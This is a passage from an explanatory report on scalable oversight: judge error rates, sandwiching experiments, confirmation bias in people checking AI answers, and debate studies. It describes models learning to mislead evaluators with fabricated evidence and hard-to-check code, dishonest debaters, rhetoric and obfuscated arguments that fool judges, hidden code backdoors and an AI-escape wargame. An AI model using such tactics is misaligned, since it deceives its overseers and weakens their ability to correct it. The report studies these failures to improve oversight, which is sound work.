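The theorem also applies to human judges, because its proof uses only the joint pattern of verdicts and correct answers. Dorner and colleagues state that it covers any biased evaluator, including crowdworkers whose majority vote is less accurate than the system. Their experiments did not test this, since none used people as the cheap judges. The theorem doesn't cover tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing one. If a judge makes half as many mistakes as the system, for example, the limit for prediction-powered inference rises from doubling the number of expert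 labels to quadrupling it.

The theorem also proves less than the argument against human-subject studies claims, because it assumes that somebody can supply correct labels. It shows that using weak judges does little to reduce the number of correct labels needed, but it doesn't cover the case where none are available.

One way around the limit is to accept an estimator that may be biased. The hospital could assume that the nurses' error rates are the same for the new chatbot as for the old one, and use them to correct the new approval rate without any new expert labels. If the assumption is false, the corrected rate will be wrong, and collecting more verdicts from the nurses won't show by how much.

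### When the judges' error rates change

An experiment in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gives some reason to doubt that error rates stay the same. People judged answers from the same model before and after RLHF, and the researchers scored their verdicts against known answers. By the definitions used here, the participants were overseers under test, and the experiment measured how *t* changed.

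For a reading task, Wen and colleagues recruited 35 evaluators through the freelancing site Upwork. Each question concerned a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and had two possible answers. The model chose one and argued for it. The evaluator could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. For a programming task, 10 students had ten minutes per program to decide whether it was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. Each task used 250 questions, evaluators earned more for correct decisions, and nobody saw the same question twice.

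Wen and colleagues trained the reading model once with a reward model trained on people's judgments of arguments in a similar task, and once with a reward model trained on general preferences between chatbot answers. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. They chose this method because students in a pilot study had mostly relied on simple tests.

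Approval rose by 6.0 and 9.4 percentage points on the reading task and by 14.3 on the programming task, while correctness barely improved. To keep the difficulty constant, Wen and colleagues measured wrongly approved answers only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training:

| Task | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% |
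| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

For programming, *t* fell from about 0.70 to 0.52. The students spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become careless. The trained model's faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test a student wrote. On the reading task, the trained model supported wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing fabricated evidence.

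Wen and colleagues presented this as an unintended result of standard training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and disagreed. During training for the reading task, the software had cut each story off after about 480 tokens. When they asked GPT-4o to check the shortened stories, it found that 86 to 88% no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model didn't see the story at all, so it could only reward arguments for sounding right. Given both problems, the model being trained had little chance to learn to answer correctly. In the programming task, the software cut short about a third of the problem descriptions.

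Chandna and colleagues then retrained a model on the reading task with the general reward model and full stories. They also switched to a newer base model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original set-up. When they shortened the stories again and hid them from the reward model, but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. But the original pattern, in which reward rises while accuracy falls, did not return, so it depended on more than the missing text.

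In a reply printed with the forum version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, the original team said that many training frameworks cut off long texts. They had withheld the stories from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long document. They now called the trained system a "model organism", meaning a model that researchers build to exhibit a problem they want to study. This is a considerable retreat, because the original paper had contrasted its approach with studies that deliberately induce misleading behaviour.

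The critique seriously weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading, but it casts less doubt on the measurements of people. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human experiment, retrain the programming model or test the task-specific reward model. They also accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in products optimized for users' feedback. Whatever caused the change in the models, the same evaluators approved many more wrong answers from one version than from another. *t* therefore depends on both the judge and the system, so a hospital cannot assume that it will stay the same after an update.

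In one result, s + t may even have fallen below 1. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators' verdicts were wrong 42.9% of the time before training and 58.5% afterwards. If the model's answers were right about half the time, as they were with the general reward model, s + t fell from about 1.14 to 0.83, and evaluators became more likely to approve a wrong answer than a correct one.

The experiment shows that evaluators' error rates can rise a lot even when the system becomes no more accurate. It doesn't show what happens when a system has more knowledge than its evaluators, because the models were small, with about seven billion parameters, and the reading model did little better than guessing. The evaluators also had only a few minutes, and with more time they might have caught many of the errors.

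Wen and colleagues could see this only because they had an answer key. Without it, they would have seen approval rise in all three experiments and might have concluded that the models had improved. Except when judges are independent, researchers can measure *s* and *t* only on items whose answers somebody already knows, as in sandwiching experiments.

The error rates then have to carry over to the items that nobody has checked. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of peer review, used an AI classifier to decide whether points from two reviewers were similar. The classifier had s = 0.871 and t = 0.968 on 164 labelled pairs, and the study used these values to correct its results for 65,704 pairs. Some of those pairs came from two human reviewers, but the labelled set had no pairs of this kind. The study calls the assumption that the error rates carry over "plausible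 but untested". In this case, somebody could test it by labelling some of the pairs from two human reviewers.

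## Sandwiching: testing overseers on questions with known answers

A sandwiching experiment tests whether some form of help lets overseers reach the right answers even though the model knows more than they do. The researchers withhold the answer key until the end.

### From debate to sandwiching

The design responded to a problem with testing debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Developers want to use debate for questions that have no other source of truth, since otherwise they could train the model on that source. But without another source, nobody can tell whether a debate ended with the right answer. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) proposed starting with questions whose answers the experimenters know and the judge doesn't.

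AI systems could not yet debate in ordinary language, so people would play the debaters as well as the judge. Two experts would debate a question considered settled in their field before a layperson, and one of the experts would lie. In an informal trial with a question from theoretical computer science, the layperson believed the liar because the layperson had misunderstood the question and the honest expert never noticed. In the next trial, the judge could ask questions.

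Irving and Askell also listed what a good test needs. The false answer has to be plausible, or the honest side will win even with a poor judge. The debaters must know more than the judge, but the judge must be able to check something, so a coin toss that only the debaters saw would be a poor topic. The test also has to hide signs of lying that an AI system wouldn't show. In one prototype, two people argued over whether a photograph showed a cat or a dog, and each could show the judge only one pixel. The honest player usually won. But a judge could also identify the liar by asking both players to name as many details as possible in 15 seconds, because people are slow to invent details, and that method may not work on an AI system.

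They also asked whether people who judge well in one field judge well in others. If not, good results on questions with known answers are little reason to trust the same judges on questions whose answers are unknown.

Ajeya Cotra's *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021) applied a similar idea to existing AI models. It proposed trying to align models that already were, or could become, "superhuman" at particular tasks. The word has a weaker sense here than in the rest of this report, because it includes a model that knows more medicine than most people but less than a doctor. The design is called sandwiching because it depends on the model falling between non-experts, who know less, and experts, who can check the result.

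### The procedure

Bowman and colleagues explain the design with an example of Cotra's, in which people without medical training try to get sound medical advice from GPT-3. The model had absorbed a great deal of medical research, along with outdated studies and uninformed posts from social media. An experiment would go as follows:

1. **Task.** The researchers choose a task that experts do well and that the non-experts and the model, each working alone, do clearly worse.
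2. **Overseers.** They recruit people who understand the task and make an honest effort but lack some essential knowledge. In the medical example, these people may not consult a clinician or the medical literature.
3. **Model.** They choose a model that has most of the necessary knowledge but doesn't use it reliably. A little prompting or further training would make it perform well, yet it performs poorly when someone simply asks.
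4. **Assistance.** The overseers use the procedure under test to get good answers. They might cross-examine the model, judge a debate between two copies of it, or retrain it. They stop when they are convinced that the answers are reliable.
5. **Scoring.** Only now do the experts look at the results. They compare them with what the same model achieves under their own careful supervision.
6. **Baselines.** The researchers also record how well the overseers do without the model and how well the model does without the overseers.

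Deciding when to stop is an important part of the overseers' job, because nobody could confirm their success if the model knew more than every expert. When the experts find serious mistakes, the researchers change the procedure and run the experiment again. Bowman and colleagues hope to find procedures that work on the first attempt, without corrections from experts, across many tasks and with increasingly capable models. Researchers would still need to test separately whether those procedures keep working as the capability gap widens.

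The choice of procedure also affects how demanding the test is. A model assigned the wrong side of a debate will look for the most convincing evidence for a false answer, even if it is normally helpful. Bowman and colleagues regard this as an advantage because it exposes overseers to skilful misleading arguments without anyone having to build a deceptive model.

### The first experiment

Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version of sandwiching in 2022, using a chatbot with 52 billion parameters. Overseers could talk to the chatbot but not retrain it, and an answer key replaced the experts.

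One task used exam questions from MMLU, many of which require specialist knowledge. The other used questions from the QuALITY dataset about stories of around 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes for a story that usually takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, so they had to rely on the chatbot, which had the full text, to find the relevant passages. Five people worked on each task. They answered 100 four-option multiple-choice questions with the chatbot's help and then a different 100 without it.

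| Who answered | Knowledge questions | Timed reading questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, best automatic method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Weighted vote of four people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The best automatic method had the model write 20 chains of reasoning for each question and answer from the one a reward model preferred. People working with the model beat this by about 10 percentage points on both tasks, which closed roughly 40% of the gap to the experts on the knowledge questions and 37% on the reading questions. The expert figures are only rough reference points, because the one for knowledge questions is a guess at how a committee of specialists would perform and the one for reading comes from people who had no time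 limit.

Bowman and colleagues called the results encouraging but did not consider the method good enough to oversee more capable systems. Participants' average confidence on the knowledge questions rose from 54% without the model to 80% with it. But on the 84 questions where the weighted vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time. Participants sometimes accepted false claims because the claims sounded plausible and participants had no good way to check them.

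Participants in the experiment also never had to decide for themselves when their method was reliable enough to stop refining it, as overseers of a superhuman system would have to. Bowman and colleagues showed them the correct answer after each question so that they could find out which strategies worked. This feedback probably didn't inflate the scores much, since accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second half of the assisted questions.

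The table also leaves out two people, one of the five participants on each task. Working alone, one scored 84% on the knowledge questions and the other scored 89% on the reading questions. Both did far better than the other participants and also beat the model, so they could not stand in for overseers who know less than the system they oversee. Excluding them fits the design, but it leaves four people per task and makes it harder to notice cases in which the model's help is useless.

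### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

Participants attributed their success to asking about each option separately, resetting the conversation to see whether the model would contradict itself, and requesting quotations that they could look up in the story. If these techniques produced the gains, they might also help against a more capable model.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, obtained the transcripts and found a pattern that does not fit this explanation well. On the knowledge questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before giving a correct answer and 5.6 before a wrong one. In a replication with a stronger model, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. The paper's conference version, *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), reports that participants in the first dataset were most accurate when they sent the model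 no messages.

Recchia and colleagues suggest that a simple strategy accounts for part of the gain. Participants may have given their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted what the model told them. This doesn't require being able to tell when the model is wrong.

A rough calculation shows how far the strategy could go. Suppose that a person knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and that the model is right on a share *m* of the rest. The strategy then gives:

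accuracy = k + (1 − k)·m

On four-option questions, a person who knows 43% of the answers and guesses the rest will score about 57%, as Bowman's participants did without help. If that person instead uses the model's answers for the rest, and the model is right on 57.2% of them, the expected score is 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572, or 75.6%. The participants scored 75.4% with the model's help.

A match this close is partly luck, because the calculation assumes that people either know an answer or have no idea, and that the model is equally accurate on the questions they know and the ones they don't. The calculation shows that participants could have achieved their score without evaluating the model at all, though it cannot establish what they actually did.

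The transcripts don't settle the matter either. People probably write more messages when a question is hard, so long conversations may reflect difficulty rather than cause errors. The roughly 400 answers in the original data all came from only four people, but the statistical tests treat those answers as independent.

On the reading task, by contrast, Recchia and colleagues found no relationship between the number of messages and accuracy, and the same calculation gives 72%, almost five points below the actual score. They point out that participants could hardly know the answers to questions about a story they had no time to read. Participants could, however, check the model by asking for a quotation and finding it in the text.

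If the strategy explains the gain on the knowledge questions, the gain will shrink as models improve. Under the same assumptions, the advantage over the model alone is k(1 − m). This was 18 points for Bowman's model, but it would be about 2 points for a model that is right 95% of the time, and less if the facts that people know are among the first that a better model learns.

### A test with less prior knowledge

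Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment with questions that participants were unlikely to answer correctly without help, except by guessing. They recruited 192 people through the website Prolific and gave each of them four two-option questions, one each on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language. Without help, participants chose correctly 55% of the time, slightly better than chance.

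Every participant received three questions that the model had answered correctly in advance and one that it had answered incorrectly. They were told that the model was usually but not always right, and were given the interrogation tips that Bowman's participants had recommended. They could question the model for as long as they liked but couldn't look anything up elsewhere. The median time was about seven minutes per question.

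The extended version of the paper is inconsistent about which model this was. Its introduction to the experiment mentions GPT-4, but its method section and appendix name GPT-3.5. The conference version specifies the March 2023 release of GPT-3.5.

After talking to the model, participants were right 71% of the time. They would have scored 75% by accepting its original answer to every question, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.007).

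Separating the two kinds of mistake makes the reason clearer. Each of the 192 participants had one wrong answer to catch, and 72 of them ended up with the correct answer instead. The overall score of 71% implies that participants also rejected about 100 of the 576 correct answers. In the notation of the previous section, they approved about 82% of correct answers (*s*) and rejected about 38% of wrong ones (*t*).

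Where a question has two options, an overseer who rejects one answer has chosen the other. She therefore does better than someone who always defers only if she corrects more answers than she spoils:

t(1 − a) > (1 − s)·a

Here *a* is the model's accuracy. If the model is right three times out of four, *t* has to be more than three times 1 − *s*. These participants would have had to catch over half of the errors to make up for the correct answers they lost.

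Not all of the 72 corrections were due to good oversight, either. In 20 of the conversations, GPT-3.5 had given the wrong answer beforehand but supported the correct one this time. In another 40, participants found contradictions in the model's statements or combined pieces of information to work out the answer. Recchia and colleagues doubt that looking for contradictions would work against a model that deceives competently or is consistently mistaken.

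As a form of help, half of the participants first read two arguments by the model, one for each option, which amounts to a single-turn debate. This group scored 73% and the other 69%. In the planned analysis, the two groups did not differ significantly in how much they improved. In an exploratory analysis, participants who had read both arguments were more accurate on the questions the model had got wrong. These made up only a quarter of the questions, so even a large benefit there would add little to the overall score.

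The arguments seem to have worked by making people trust the model less. Someone who began undecided and moved by the average amount would have ended up 83% confident in the model's answer without the arguments and 74% confident with them. Lower confidence helps when the model is wrong, but this model was usually right, and participants who read the arguments gave less accurate probabilities overall than those who didn't.

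### When research makes a wrong answer more convincing

Seven minutes of conversation with no outside sources is a weak form of oversight. For their second experiment, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 British freelancers through Upwork. Each worked on 48 questions from the same four fields over several weeks and could earn at least $840. Both versions of the paper list the model in this experiment as the June 2023 version of GPT-4.

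Participants first estimated the probability that each option was correct. They then read GPT-4's answer and reasoning and gave new probabilities. After about 20 minutes of online research without AI tools, they gave their final probabilities. GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions, and participants again knew that it was usually but not always correct. Half of the participants also received six questions that GPT-4 had written to guide their research, each with a note on its importance.

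Always accepting GPT-4's answer would have scored 75%. Participants without the research questions averaged 74%, and those with them 73%. Scores varied so little between participants that even a two-point benefit from the research questions is unlikely. In the first of two recruitment waves, the research questions slightly reduced accuracy. This effect disappeared in the second wave, in which participants earned an extra $15 for every correct answer, but that wave was also smaller and had different instructions.

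GPT-4's guidance was poor. For the questions it had got wrong, specialists thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Even among the suggestions GPT-4 had marked as high priority, the figure was 55%.

More worryingly, when GPT-4 was wrong, participants in both groups were on average more confident in its answer after looking for evidence than before, though their confidence rose less than it did when GPT-4 was right. Participants' written comments in the conference version help explain the increase. Several said they had found nothing to contradict the AI's answer and took that as support for it. Another had not understood the legal question well enough to decide and chose the AI's answer because "more often than not, AI is correct".

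Recchia and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. It is reasonable to become somewhat more confident when a search finds no contradiction, because a search is more likely to find one if the answer is wrong. But across many wrong answers, someone who weighs evidence well should become less confident on average.

Another possible explanation is that the questions GPT-4 got wrong are ones on which ordinary websites also mislead laypeople. Both groups saw GPT-4's answer, so the experiment cannot show how the answer affected people's research. Testing this explanation would require randomly assigning some participants to do the research without seeing the answer.

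Ten additional people answered the same questions using only web searches. They averaged 73%, about the same as everyone else, but their scores varied much more. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 participants in the main experiment, while two others scored only 50% and 58%. Among participants who saw GPT-4's answers without the guidance, the standard deviation was 4 points, or about two questions out of 48, compared with 12 points in the web-search group. We would expect such uniform scores, close to 75%, from people who mostly deferred to GPT-4. Seeing the answers may have helped weak researchers and held back strong ones. However, Recchia and colleagues did not assign people to the web-search group at random, and ten people are too few for firm conclusions.

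They also tried to pass on the skills of the two top-scoring researchers. They trained GPT-4o on records of how those two had searched, then had it produce similar records for new questions. GPT-4o was no more accurate with these records than when it was asked directly.

### How much the null results establish

The two versions of the paper report the same main figures but present them differently. The 2025 version treats the experiments as two studies of similar importance. In the conference version, Recchia and colleagues begin with the reanalysis of Bowman's transcripts and describe the GPT-3.5 experiment as preliminary work. They also add to the abstract that their null results apply only to the simple procedures and settings they tested and, in their view, have little relevance to the prospects of scalable oversight in general.

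That restraint is justified, because the experiments are better evidence about how to test a procedure than about whether any good procedure exists. Neither experiment tested a debate with several rounds. All of the questions had two options, the judges were laypeople, and one form of help consisted largely of bad advice. Recchia and colleagues note that confirmation bias might be weaker with better procedures or with expert judges, who would find the answers easier to evaluate. The models also date from 2023.

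### What a valid test has to rule out

A test of oversight needs to compare the overseers with someone who always accepts the model's answer. Many experiments have avoided this comparison by having the AI adviser argue for the wrong answer half the time. This usefully gives researchers as much data on wrong answers as on right ones. But always deferring to such an adviser scores only 50%, which is easy to beat. The design also removes the overseer's main reason for trusting the system, which is that it is usually right.

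Recchia and colleagues therefore recommend using open consultancy, in which the model chooses which answer to argue for, as a baseline. They knew of no published experiment in which a procedure with human judges had beaten this baseline when a leading model was the adviser. The extended version of their paper mentions a form that is even harder to beat, in which developers first train the adviser to be convincing.

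Researchers also have to exclude gains that come from facts the participants know and the model doesn't. They can choose questions on which people do little better than chance, as in the GPT-3.5 experiment. Or they can record each participant's first answer and confidence, and calculate what that person would have scored by keeping the answers they were sure of and deferring to the model on the others. If the help they receive improves their judgment of the model, participants should score above that level. A team may legitimately benefit from its own knowledge in real work, but those gains aren't evidence that people can evaluate a system that knows more than they do.

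Results should be reported separately for questions the model gets right and questions it gets wrong. An overall average can hide the benefit of a procedure that helps people catch more of the model's errors, as the paired arguments seem to have helped them do. It can also make a procedure look good when it only encourages people to trust a model that is usually right.

As models improve, it becomes harder for overseers to do better than simply deferring to the model, even if the overseers stay exactly as good as they were. The hospital's nurses approved 90% of correct answers and rejected 70% of wrong ones. If every question had two options, they would score 86% with a chatbot that is right 80% of the time, six points better than if they deferred to it. With a chatbot that is right 95% of the time, they would score 89%, six points worse than if they deferred. Deferring becomes the better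 strategy once the chatbot's accuracy exceeds 87.5%.

Yet the nurses would still catch 70% of the errors, while someone who always defers would catch none. Whether the nurses need to be more accurate than that person depends on how the hospital uses their verdicts. If a nurse's verdict replaces the chatbot's answer, patients would be better off without the nurses' review once the chatbot is more than 87.5% accurate. If the nurses only decide which answers a specialist should look at, they remain useful well beyond that point, as long as specialists can tell which flagged answers are wrong.

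## Whether results hold as the capability gap widens

The hospital's nurses caught 70% of one chatbot's errors, but they might catch a smaller share of a more capable chatbot's. A sandwiching result likewise applies to one capability gap, which is how much better the model is at the task than the people overseeing it. Bowman and colleagues tested a single chatbot. Recchia and colleagues used two models, but they also changed the participants, the time allowed and the kind of help, so their results don't show what happens when only the gap changes.

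### What extrapolation requires

Researchers need results at several gap sizes to draw any conclusion about a wider gap. Suppose the hospital tests three successive versions of its chatbot, each more capable than the last, and the nurses catch 70%, 65% and 60% of the errors. Extending a straight line through these points gives a prediction of 55% for the next version. The first result alone would not have shown whether the rate was falling.

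The hospital also needs a reason to expect the line to continue. The nurses may mostly catch answers that contradict the printed leaflet, and each version may make fewer of those mistakes. Once those are gone, only a pharmacologist might recognize the remaining errors, and the nurses' catch rate could drop to almost zero. Three points on a line can't rule this out, but knowing how the nurses find errors would help the hospital judge how likely it is. If they look up every dose in a reference book, the method should keep working for as long as the book covers the questions.

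Researchers can widen the capability gap by using a stronger model or by recruiting overseers who know less. Less knowledgeable overseers are easy to find, but their situation may differ from that of experts facing a superhuman system. A teenager checking a pharmacist's work lacks knowledge that other people have and could teach, while a pharmacist checking a superhuman system might face reasoning that nobody knows how to check. These gaps could call for different kinds of oversight even if they were equally wide by some measure.

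Debate is a good case for working through these requirements because researchers have repeatedly tested it with human judges, and its supporters have an argument for why it should keep working as AI systems improve.

### How a debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a safety method in 2018. The details vary, but a typical experiment now runs as follows:

1. The researchers choose a question with two possible answers and assign one answer to each debater.
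2. Both debaters write an opening argument without seeing the other's.
3. In later rounds, each debater reads the opponent's arguments, attacks them and defends its own. In some versions, the judge can ask questions between rounds.
4. The judge picks an answer and usually says how confident she is. The debater who argued for that answer wins.

If developers used debate for training, they would reward the winner. A debater who lied would risk exposure by its opponent, so honesty would be the better strategy as long as refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly. This premise is also the reason to expect debate to work across a wider gap, because a more capable liar would face an equally capable opponent, and the judge would only have to follow their exchange.

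Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. This baseline is easier to beat than the open consultancy that Recchia and colleagues recommend.

### Experiments with human judges

Early tests of debate found no benefit. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 writers to argue for right or wrong answers to questions from QuALITY, the story dataset that Bowman and colleagues later used. Each argument came with up to three quotations. Then 194 crowdworkers had 90 seconds with the story to choose between two answers. They were most accurate when they saw the quotations without the arguments. But the writers did not respond to each other, so nobody pointed out the flaws in the opposing case.

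In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added a round of counter-arguments. They selected the better-performing half of 32 pilot judges and gave them up to five minutes per judgment. The arguments still made no significant difference.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) changed the task so that judges could not see any of the story. Debaters could reveal short quotations, which the software verified as genuine, and judges could continue the debate for as long as they liked, though doing so slightly lowered their score. The 19 participants included 12 members of New York University's debate team and six of the researchers. They took turns as debaters and judges, and some sessions used GPT-4 as the debater or consultant instead.

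Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, kept the hidden story and the certified quotations but used only AI debaters, who argued for three rounds. The researchers trained 30 people as judges and kept 21, selecting them for how well they agreed with each other and explained their decisions.

| Experiment | Debaters | Judges without debate | Judges with debate | Judges with a consultant |
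|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, with counter-arguments | People | 74.8% | 72.2% | Not tested |
| Michael and colleagues | People | About 50% (guessing) | 84% | 74% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | About 50% (guessing) | 78% | 80% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 60% | 88% | 78% |

These results don't show that debate began to work because the debaters got better. Parrish's judges could look through the story themselves and were right about three times in four without any arguments. In the later experiments, judges depended entirely on what the debaters told them, so debate could help them much more.

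The later experiments also created the gap by giving debaters a text that the judges lacked, but the debaters didn't necessarily reason better. Certified quotations gave the judges some facts that neither side could dispute. When Khan and colleagues removed the quotations in a test with AI judges, accuracy fell. They note that without certified evidence, a dishonest debater could invent a different story. Debates about questions at the limits of human knowledge may not have an agreed text to quote from. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports in its review of earlier work that debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly in experiments by Kenton and colleagues (2024) without a hidden text.

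### What happens as debaters improve

Michael and colleagues suggest that as AI systems become more skilled, debate gets better and consultancy gets worse. Their human debaters were more skilled than GPT-4, and judges were six percentage points more accurate with human debaters than with AI ones, but six points less accurate with human consultants than with AI ones. However, this trend is based on only two skill levels, and neither difference is statistically significant. The human and AI conditions also differed in more than skill, since the AI debaters joined only in July 2023, five months after data collection began.

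Their analysis of mistakes helps explain why a trend might exist. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, which a better debater might have found. In 52% of the failed consultancies, the judge could not get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant, and a better consultant would presumably hide it more successfully. Michael and colleagues add that dishonest debaters would improve too. There may be effective dishonest strategies that none of their participants discovered.

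Khan and colleagues tested many more levels of skill. They created 20 debaters from four language models. To make some of them more persuasive, they generated up to 32 versions of each argument and used the one that another model predicted the judge would prefer. This selection didn't use the correct answers. The debaters then competed in a tournament that rated how persuasive each one was.

Judges were more accurate when they watched two copies of a highly rated debater than two copies of a poorly rated one. Greater persuasiveness helped a debater more when defending the correct answer, so the honest side's advantage grew. Judges became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. Extrapolation needs this kind of evidence, which includes both a trend across many levels of persuasiveness and an explanation for it.

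But the judges in this part of the experiment were AI models. The 88% accuracy for human judges comes only from debates between highly persuasive debaters, so it doesn't show how people's accuracy changes as debaters become more persuasive. Khan and colleagues also note that developers had trained all the models with human feedback, which tends to make them honest. Such models may be unusually bad at defending falsehoods, and debaters that had learned to deceive might not show the same pattern.

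### Rhetoric that helps either side

In Khan's study, selecting for persuasiveness happened to favour the truth. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) instead tested styles of argument that could help either side. AI debaters argued about four detective stories with known culprits. One debater accused the culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers had most often thought guilty. The human judges had not read the story.

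Liu and colleagues then rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a weakness in human judgment. They used four methods:

- relying on an early framing to influence how judges saw the later evidence (anchoring)
- making the argument longer
- including logical fallacies
- using technical or legal jargon

The researchers applied each method to both sides of every story and made two versions each time. With one unaltered debate per story, this produced 68 debates, and each of 369 participants judged one.

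On average, the changes moved verdicts towards the altered side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four methods ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own. The experiment is decent evidence that the methods work as a group, but it can't show which of them are responsible.

Before recruiting participants, Liu and colleagues had six AI models judge each altered debate. They kept a debate only if the change had moved at least one model towards the altered side and none away from it, and they rewrote the others until they passed. The 8.6 points are therefore not an estimate of how much rhetoric would distort an ordinary debate. The debaters were also told to use these methods, so the experiment doesn't show whether training would lead them to do so.

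Only one side in each debate used the method, whereas training would give both debaters the same incentive to use it. If both used it equally well, its effects might partly cancel out. Judges' verdicts could still become less accurate, because they would depend more on who used the method better and less on who was right.

Participants also had trouble identifying the culprit. They were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when the accuser spoke second. The design split participants about equally between the two orders, so overall accuracy was only about 52%, hardly better than guessing. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to speaking order. However, the culprit's accuser always spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, so the stories in which the accuser spoke second may have been harder. Running every story in both orders would distinguish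 between these explanations.

Some participants may have been able to resist the rhetoric. The 88 who correctly identified the altered side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But they identified it after giving their verdict, so some may have called a side biased because they had just rejected it. Participants whose written explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Liu and colleagues suggest testing whether directing judges' attention to such evidence would help.

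The experiment didn't vary the debaters' ability, so it doesn't show how the effect would change as the capability gap widens. Rhetoric would become a greater problem if stronger models got better at exploiting judges with it faster than their opponents got better at exposing it.

### Arguments whose mistakes nobody can find

Debate can fail even when the judge is careful and ignores rhetoric. In *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described a weakness that emerged in debates between people. A dishonest debater makes a long argument that contains a mistake, but neither debater knows where it is. The honest debater may have good reason to believe the conclusion is false but still be unable to refute the argument.

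Suppose the argument has 100 plausible-looking steps, one of which is wrong. The honest debater can say only that there must be a mistake somewhere. The judge can't treat this as a refutation, because a dishonest debater could say the same about a sound argument. Checking one step at random gives her a 1% chance of finding the mistake. If she accepts every long argument that nobody has refuted, dishonest debaters can win with false conclusions, but if she rejects them all, honest debaters will lose whenever the truth takes a long argument to establish.

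The premise that refuting a lie is easier than telling one fails when the dishonest debater only needs to construct a complicated argument, while the honest debater has to search it for the mistake. Making both debaters more capable doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because the honest one can search more steps but the dishonest one can write longer arguments.

Khan and colleagues include Barnes's work among the early debate studies that used human debaters. Its participants were far less capable than the AI systems debate is meant for, but the weakness they revealed comes from the rules of debate rather than their own limitations. Such a finding can apply to a wider capability gap more easily than a high accuracy score can. A strategy that lets a person win dishonestly will still be available to a superhuman debater unless researchers change the rules, whereas a high score may only mean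 that nobody in the experiment found such a strategy.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues changed the rules of debate in 2025 by proposing prover–estimator debate, which Carro and colleagues describe as a recursive procedure intended to mitigate obfuscated arguments. One AI system, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims. Another, the estimator, gives each a probability of being true. The prover then picks a smaller claim whose probability it considers too high or too low, and the process continues with that claim.

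Without having to find the mistake, the estimator can give each step in the 100-step example a 99% chance of being correct. If the prover can't identify the wrong step either, it can't show that any particular estimate is off. If the chances are independent, the probability that all 100 steps are correct is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the judge has no reason to accept the conclusion.

The mathematical guarantee assumes stability, meaning that small changes in these probabilities don't greatly change the conclusion. The 100-step argument isn't stable, because raising each step's chance of being correct from 99% to 99.9% would raise the whole argument's chance from 37% to about 90%. An honest prover would therefore need a more stable argument for the same conclusion, and nobody knows how many important questions have one. The proof also doesn't establish how well real people or AI systems would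 perform their roles.

### A model of oversight success

Few experiments have varied the gap systematically. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, did so with AI models on both sides. They had models of different ability play four games, in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent from getting away with something:

- **Mafia.** Five villagers try to identify one hidden enemy through discussion and voting.
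- **Debate.** A judge tries to pick the right answer after two debaters have argued.
- **Backdoor Code.** An overseer inspects a program for a flaw that the opponent may have hidden there.
- **Wargames.** An AI system tries to escape from a fictional company while a monitor tries to prevent it. A third model decides what happens.

Each model received one rating for its skill as an overseer and another for its skill as an opponent. The ratings use the Elo system from chess:

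chance that the overseer wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating) ÷ 400))

Equal ratings give the overseer a 50% chance. An overseer rated 400 points lower wins about 9% of the time.

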